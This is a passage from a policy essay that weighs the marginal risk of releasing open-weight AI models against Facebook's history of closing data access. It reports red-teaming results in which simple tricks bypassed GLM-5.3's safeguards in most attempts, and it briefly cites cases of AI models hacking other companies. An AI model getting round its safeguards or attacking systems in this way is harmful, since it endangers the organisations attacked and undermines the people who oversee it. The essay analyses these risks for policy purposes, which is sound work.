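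Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put this comparison at the centre of the debate in early 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who alleged a risk from open models to identify the threat, then describe the risk and the defences that existed without those models. The next steps were to show the marginal risk that open models added, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state any assumptions. Many of the earlier studies they examined, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, skipped some of these steps. They concluded that nobody yet had enough evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

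That July the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from similar models with closed weights, other technology such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right test.

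This test has been harder to apply than to agree on. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss for malicious tasks and judged its marginal risk to be small, but called their estimate noisy. They could not give every rival model the same malicious training, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing models and tools, and that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow because people keep modifying the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

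The useful comparison for a released model is with whatever an attacker could really have used instead, which may be a weaker open model or a stronger closed one that somebody has found a way to trick. A developer can truthfully say that closed models are more capable than the one it is publishing, but a criminal may not be able to make a closed model help. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study was published through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that Z.ai's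 previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology.

### How replaceable was friend data?

Facebook's data deserves the same test. The ICO found evidence of what Cambridge Analytica held in September 2015, including the following.

| Data | Items per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
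| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |

Someone who appeared in all five sets had about 4,130 items on file. Only 580, or 14%, were likes or personality items, and the firm could obtain the rest without Facebook. Voter files, for example, already gave it names and addresses. But the number of items is a poor measure of their value, because Kogan's method depended on likes, and 3,000 facts about shopping may reveal less about a person's character than likes do. The firm also held a record of who was friends with whom, which no voter file contains.

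Facebook had no close rival as a source of data on likes and friendships. When it closed version 1 of the Graph API, most developers could not get the same information about the same people from another company, so the closure was effective against future collection. A single AI developer achieves much less by keeping its weights private if others soon publish comparable models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

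*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index of general ability. It counted each open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

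Other measurements differ. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that result in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 sets of tests covering various abilities.

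| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months |
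| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months |

Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which may explain why the gap is larger on private ones. A developer can also hold back one ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software fault) before releasing the weights. An open-weight model can therefore be three months behind in general ability but further behind in hacking. All these figures exclude unreleased closed models, so the gap to the most advanced models is probably larger.

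The open–closed gap also differs from the head start that a particular release gives attackers. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index, had been available for almost four weeks. By that measure, Ergo gave attackers no new ability. Some attackers may still have been able to run Ergo but not Kimi, because at four bits per weight, Ergo's roughly 1.1 trillion weights take up about 550 GB and Kimi's roughly 2.8 trillion take up about 1,400 GB. If a company instead published the weights of the best closed model, the public would get its abilities several months before an open rival matched them, assuming that recent gaps persist.

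### An example: a release g months early

Suppose a developer has a model that can break into a certain kind of hospital software. If the developer keeps the weights private, another developer will publish an equally capable model g months later.

1. Hospitals will finish replacing the software in 12 months, whatever the developer does.
2. In each month when such a model is public and hospitals still use the old software, there is a 2% chance of a serious attack, independently of other months.
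3. Nobody can carry out the attack without such a model.

If the developer publishes now, attackers have 12 months, and the probability of at least one serious attack is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%. If it holds back, they have only 12 − g months. The marginal risk is the difference:

0.98^(12 − g) − 0.98¹².

| Head start, g | Risk if it publishes | Risk if it holds back | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
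| 1 month | 21.5% | 19.9% | 1.6 points |
| 3 months | 21.5% | 16.6% | 4.9 points |
| 6 months | 21.5% | 11.4% | 10.1 points |
| 12 months or more | 21.5% | 0% | 21.5 points |

Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, while Barry estimates a lag of about six months in cybersecurity. If a developer were publishing a model as good as the best closed ones, its estimate of the marginal risk would be twice as high using Barry's figure as using Raschka's.

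The first assumption has a large effect on the result. If hospitals start their 12 months of work only when a dangerous model becomes public, holding back postpones the same 21.5% risk, so publishing adds no risk over the whole period. If publication lets the hospitals' own engineers use the model and finish in 9 months, the risk after release falls to 16.6%. Publishing is then 3.3 points safer than holding back if holding back would give hospitals a one-month head start, but 5.2 points riskier if it would give them six months.

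Events in 2026 resembled the example. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues analysed GLM-5.3 about five months after the announcement and considered its abilities similarly strong. AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

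CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that limiting access was now pointless because open models had already closed the gap.

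The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert expected more attacks, but thought the release would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a sudden change. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert admitted to being nervous about the argument but largely stood by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

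An experiment summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave some reason for concern. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. As Lambert notes, a criminal would still have to lure people to a malicious website, and a working exploit is only one stage of an attack.

The lack of a serious attack in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about an open release in April, because defenders had already had months to use Mythos when GLM-5.3 came out. It is also weak evidence about the future. At the 2% monthly risk in the example, there would be a 78% chance of a year without a serious attack. Özcan and colleagues likewise warn against treating the absence so far of catastrophic misuse of open weights as evidence of safety.

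### Why small steps add up

A developer may correctly calculate that its own release adds little, and so may the next one and the one after that. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the yearly probability of some disaster by one percentage point above the level the previous release left. If P₀ is the probability before the first release and P₁₀ the probability after the tenth, then

P₁₀ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P₁₀ − P₉).

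The weakness of the NTIA's comparison with weights already in circulation is that each release becomes part of the standard for judging the next. Ten successive releases could each add one point of risk and together add ten. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the marginal risk.

Two developers can also each use the other's release to justify their own. If Meta and DeepSeek were both about to publish models with the same dangerous ability, each could calculate that its own release would add no marginal risk, because the other's model would be available anyway. Yet if both held back, nobody outside the two companies would have the ability. The calculation is right for a company acting alone, but wrong for a government that could restrain both or for companies that could make an agreement. Where nobody can restrain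 one company, the other's caution achieves little, and defenders of open weights have a strong argument.

The rival model that makes a release look harmless may have benefited from earlier releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, closed developers often adopt techniques from open models, and open research also learns from closed systems. If one release helps a competitor finish its own model two months sooner, the next developer considering a release will have a smaller head start, so the marginal risk of releasing will be smaller too.

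Harm that builds up gradually is easy to overlook. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts a single disclosure, which investigators can examine, with harm that develops through many uses and decisions and has no obvious starting point. Cambridge Analytica was the first kind, with one app, one buyer and a contract for reporters to find. Thousands of other apps also collected friend data, which was more like the second kind and drew far less attention. If open-weight models make fraud slightly more common every year, there may be no single case that explains the increase. Someone would have to track losses for several years and work out how much of the rise would have happened with closed models alone.

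## What closing access costs

Refusing access can also do harm, as Facebook's history suggests. The company restricted access to its data in 2015, when it closed version 1 of the Graph API and ended most requests for friend data, and again in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Users gained privacy, but researchers, small developers and rival services lost data that many of them had used properly, while Facebook kept all of it.

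### Research after the closures

Kogan was one of many academics who collected data through the Graph API. The communication researcher Deen Freelon wrote that the 2018 restrictions had begun a "post-API age", because they left no way to collect Facebook data systematically within the company's terms. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers then turned to scraping, which carries legal and ethical risks, and some asked volunteers to donate copies of their own data.

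Research Live's *Researchers say Facebook restrictions will hamper studies* reported that 29 academics had signed an open letter protesting the restrictions. Internet Policy Review's *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* argued, among other things, that the restrictions would shut out third parties and make Facebook the main broker of analytics and advertising on its own network. Bruns wrote in *After the ‘APIcalypse’* that the loss of access was especially damaging to research on abuse, hate speech, trolling and disinformation. A social media company has little reason to help outsiders study those subjects.

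*A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, which covers 59 journals, has the best figures on the damage to research. The number of studies using social media data grew by about 235% between 2010 and the early 2020s, then fell between 2022 and 2024. About 36% of the studies used Facebook data and 51% used Twitter data.

The number of papers fell too late for the 2018 restrictions to be the obvious cause. Slow publication may explain part of the delay, but researchers also still had other sources. Twitter gave them free access until 2023, then charged between $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for a million. Facebook ran CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, until 2024. Closing one source seems to have had a limited effect on the total while others stayed open. A count of papers also leaves out the Facebook studies that researchers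 couldn't start.

### Small developers and rivals

There don't seem to be good figures for how many small developers failed because of the 2015 change. *Leaked documents show Facebook leveraged user data to fight rivals* (Solon and Farivar, 2019) names several apps that faded away. Lulu let women rate men they had dated, Beehive ID detected identity fraud, and Rosa Bandet was a Swedish app for breast cancer awareness. Six4Three's Pikinis helped people find photos of their friends in swimwear.

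These apps show why it is hard to add up what was lost when Facebook closed access. The friends in the swimwear photos probably did not miss Pikinis, and losing it may count as a benefit. It is harder to see who gained from losing an app about breast cancer.

Facebook also cut off particular competitors. In 2013, its policy was to refuse API access to apps that competed with its main service, and it enforced the policy by revoking permissions (Skadden, 2021). On the day Twitter launched the video app Vine that January, a Facebook manager proposed shutting off the app's access to users' friend lists. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."

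### The charge that privacy was a pretext

Six4Three sued Facebook in 2015. It alleged that Facebook had attracted developers by promising a "level playing field", then withdrawn the data their businesses needed, and that privacy was an excuse for shutting out competitors.

The evidence is a cache of about 7,000 pages, including about 4,000 pages of internal Facebook communications, mostly from 2011 to 2015. According to Solon and Farivar, the documents show that Facebook gave Amazon special access because it was buying advertising, and cut off the messaging app MessageMe because it had grown popular enough to compete. They also report that Facebook planned to present such moves to the public as privacy protection. One employee called the treatment of developers "sort of unethical".

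WHYY's *Documents show Facebook used user data as competitive weapon* describes an earlier release of more than 200 pages by a British parliamentary committee, which accused Facebook of making special deals with some developers while freezing out possible rivals. In February 2019 the committee concluded that Facebook "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws" (quoted in bit-tech, 2019). This was the opinion of politicians, and no court had made that finding.

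Facebook called the documents one-sided and defended the 2015 change, saying that Cambridge Analytica had proved it right. It also defended its rule against apps that copied its core functions, saying that such rules were normal in the industry and that YouTube, Twitter, Snap and Apple had similar ones. It then dropped the rule in December 2018, calling it out of date.

Facebook has mostly won in court. In *Six4Three v. Facebook* (2025), the California Court of Appeal held that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over what they publish or remove, barred most of the case. The court also found that Six4Three had not shown it would probably win on the remaining contract claim, and upheld an award of $683,417.50 for Facebook's legal fees. The law professor Eric Goldman has little sympathy for the developer. He writes in *Section 230 Protects Facebook’s Decision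 to Cut Off Sketchy App’s API Access* (2025) that Facebook ended the app's access for reasons that seemed obvious. Six4Three has since petitioned the US Supreme Court.

The FTC's antitrust case against Facebook also failed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook Inc* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that a general policy of refusing API access to competitors is not unlawful. PPC Land reported that the same judge ruled against the FTC again in November 2025 because the agency had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly.

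A company can act lawfully and still give a misleading reason. We can test the reason by looking at whom the restriction covered. Amazon could leak or misuse a person's data just as MessageMe could, so privacy does not explain why Amazon, an advertiser, kept access that MessageMe, a competitor, lost. But privacy does help explain the general closure of friend data. Facebook's staff were alarmed in 2013 by how much data apps were taking, and Canada's privacy commissioner had asked for a ban in 2009. Facebook probably had both privacy and commercial motives. Tom gained from the closure either way, but the commercial motive is a reason to distrust how Facebook chose its exceptions.

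### Zuckerberg against concentrated control

Zuckerberg now argues against leaving too much power in a few hands. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter Meta published in August 2026, he writes that the key to a good future is a balance of power that favours individuals. He doubts that anyone could build a single benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and one system would have to put some people's values above others'. He proposes distributing the technology so widely that people and institutions can check each other.

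He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

The example of the lawyers works only if both sides can respond equally fast. In a trial, the second lawyer can answer the first within minutes, but a hospital with the same AI as an attacker may still need months to replace its software.

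Most of the access Zuckerberg promises does not involve weights. He wants Meta to give billions of people a personal agent, with a free version, and says it will release "some" open-source models. If Meta runs the agent, it can change the terms or withdraw the service, as it withdrew friend data from developers, but it cannot do that to someone who has downloaded Glimmer. His argument about power therefore supports publishing weights more than it supports Meta's main product.

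Zuckerberg's record made some readers suspicious. Masnick observed in Techdirt that Zuckerberg recognized the danger of concentrated power at almost the same time as Meta lost that power.

Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, took a similar position. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, agreed that everyone needs capable open models, because people cannot recognise or resist AI that profiles and cheats them unless they can examine such systems themselves. But he suspected Meta of copying Google's Android strategy of giving the software away, winning the market quickly, and then adding parts that only the company controls. He said "we will have lost" if everyone who uses AI ends up on a system designed by Meta, even if that system is fully open source.

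Published weights give some protection against that strategy, since Meta can't remove copies people already have. That protection weakens over time, because users who want a newer model may have to accept whatever terms come with it.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had a more basic objection. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Aguirre pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies. He asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far more capable. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. If he is right that nobody can control such systems, neither spreading them widely nor leaving them with a few companies would make them safe.

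### The companies' letter and Anthropic's refusal

Two weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, technology companies made their own case for open weights to the US government, which was considering how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

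Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. They had commercial reasons to sign as well as principled ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. OpenAI's signature was more surprising, because days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as opposing open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign.

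In a statement from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never sought to ban open weights. He thought forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model. He instead wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

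Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release.

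His critics answered much as Six4Three had answered Facebook. The Next Web quotes the investor Bill Gurley as saying that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". It also quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it does stand to gain if rivals cannot publish their weights.

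Facebook made exceptions for favoured partners, whereas the tests Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic's own models. That makes it harder to argue that the tests are a pretext, but the same rules can still affect developers differently. A closed developer whose model fails a test might pass by adding monitoring to its servers, while a developer of open weights would have to change the model itself. This difference is unfair only if the monitoring doesn't make the closed model safer.

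### Can a closed door be opened later?

Facebook kept its data when it closed the API, and AI companies that keep their weights private also keep the capability. But outsiders lose different things in the two cases. After 2018, researchers largely lost access to Facebook's data, while anyone can still pay to use a closed model that is on the market. However, they can't look inside it, retrain it freely or be sure they can repeat an experiment on the same version next year.

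Facebook can reopen its API at any time, or open part of it to selected people, but nobody can narrow access to model weights after they are published. A developer who is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to wait, though the strength of that reason depends on whether the developer will actually publish later.

Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model would bring 100 units more benefit than closed access, at 5 units a month. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance it would cause 1,000 units of harm.

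1. If the developer publishes now, the expected result is 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.
2. If it waits six months, learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only a safe one, the result is 0.95 × (100 − 30) = 66.5.
3. If it publishes a safe model only with probability r, the result is 66.5 × r.

Waiting is better only if r is above 50/66.5, or about 75%. A critic of closed models can accept that waiting is reversible and still oppose it, if they expect the company to keep finding reasons to wait.

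Facebook's record supports that suspicion. It offered researchers a few limited programmes after 2018, then closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Meta has a better record with model weights. In August 2026 it promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, and in October it released one, Muse Spark Open. Meta also has rivals that publish comparable models, whereas Facebook had no close competitor whose openness might have embarrassed it.

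### Vetted access

A middle course is to give access only to vetted people. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook tried this through Social Science One, a partnership with academics. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, the data was less useful than promised, and researchers later learned that production errors had removed half of it.

A project on the 2020 US election was more productive. In one experiment, published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to show about 23,000 Facebook users less content from like-minded sources, and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. No outsider could have run that experiment through the old API, which supplied data but gave no control over what people saw. But the researchers depended on Meta's cooperation, which the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called "independence by permission". Meta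 has not repeated the collaboration on a comparable scale.

European law now requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. Mimizuka and colleagues collected 180 survey responses about how this access was working and interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025.

| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Refused | No decision recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
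| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and frustrated researchers may have been more likely to respond. Some applicants got access after completing the survey. Still, the interviews suggest that researchers had difficulties even after they were accepted. Meta let them download Facebook posts only from pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and profiles with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded many politicians and groups in small countries. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), an audit of several platforms, likewise found that research APIs leave out large parts of what users see.

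Some of the inconvenience is a direct response to the problem Kogan exposed. Users of Meta's library have to log in to a virtual environment through several security steps, and one researcher complained that the design was far too concerned with preventing leaks. Checking credentials would probably not have stopped Kogan, a Cambridge academic who had worked with Facebook, but keeping the data on Facebook's computers would have made it much harder for him to deliver 30 million profiles to a client.

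AI companies have also learned that vetting may not prevent leaks, because the first LLaMA model's weights leaked despite it. Anthropic let selected defenders use Claude Mythos Preview without giving them the weights. The defenders found thousands of vulnerabilities, which is a larger practical achievement than any of the social media programmes produced. This arrangement was also easier to make, because Anthropic and the defenders both wanted to find the vulnerabilities. A researcher who hopes to show that a company's product is harmful does not share that kind of goal with the company.

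For that researcher, it matters who does the vetting. In 2024 several hundred people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend accounts or threaten legal action over good-faith safety research. European law goes further for social media by letting national authorities approve researchers for access to platforms' private data. The AI Act lets the European Commission examine models and appoint independent experts to help, but it doesn't give researchers a comparable right to pursue their own questions.

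Even a fair vetting system would not help the law firm that runs Glimmer privately or the business that wants to keep using one version, because both need their own copy of the model.
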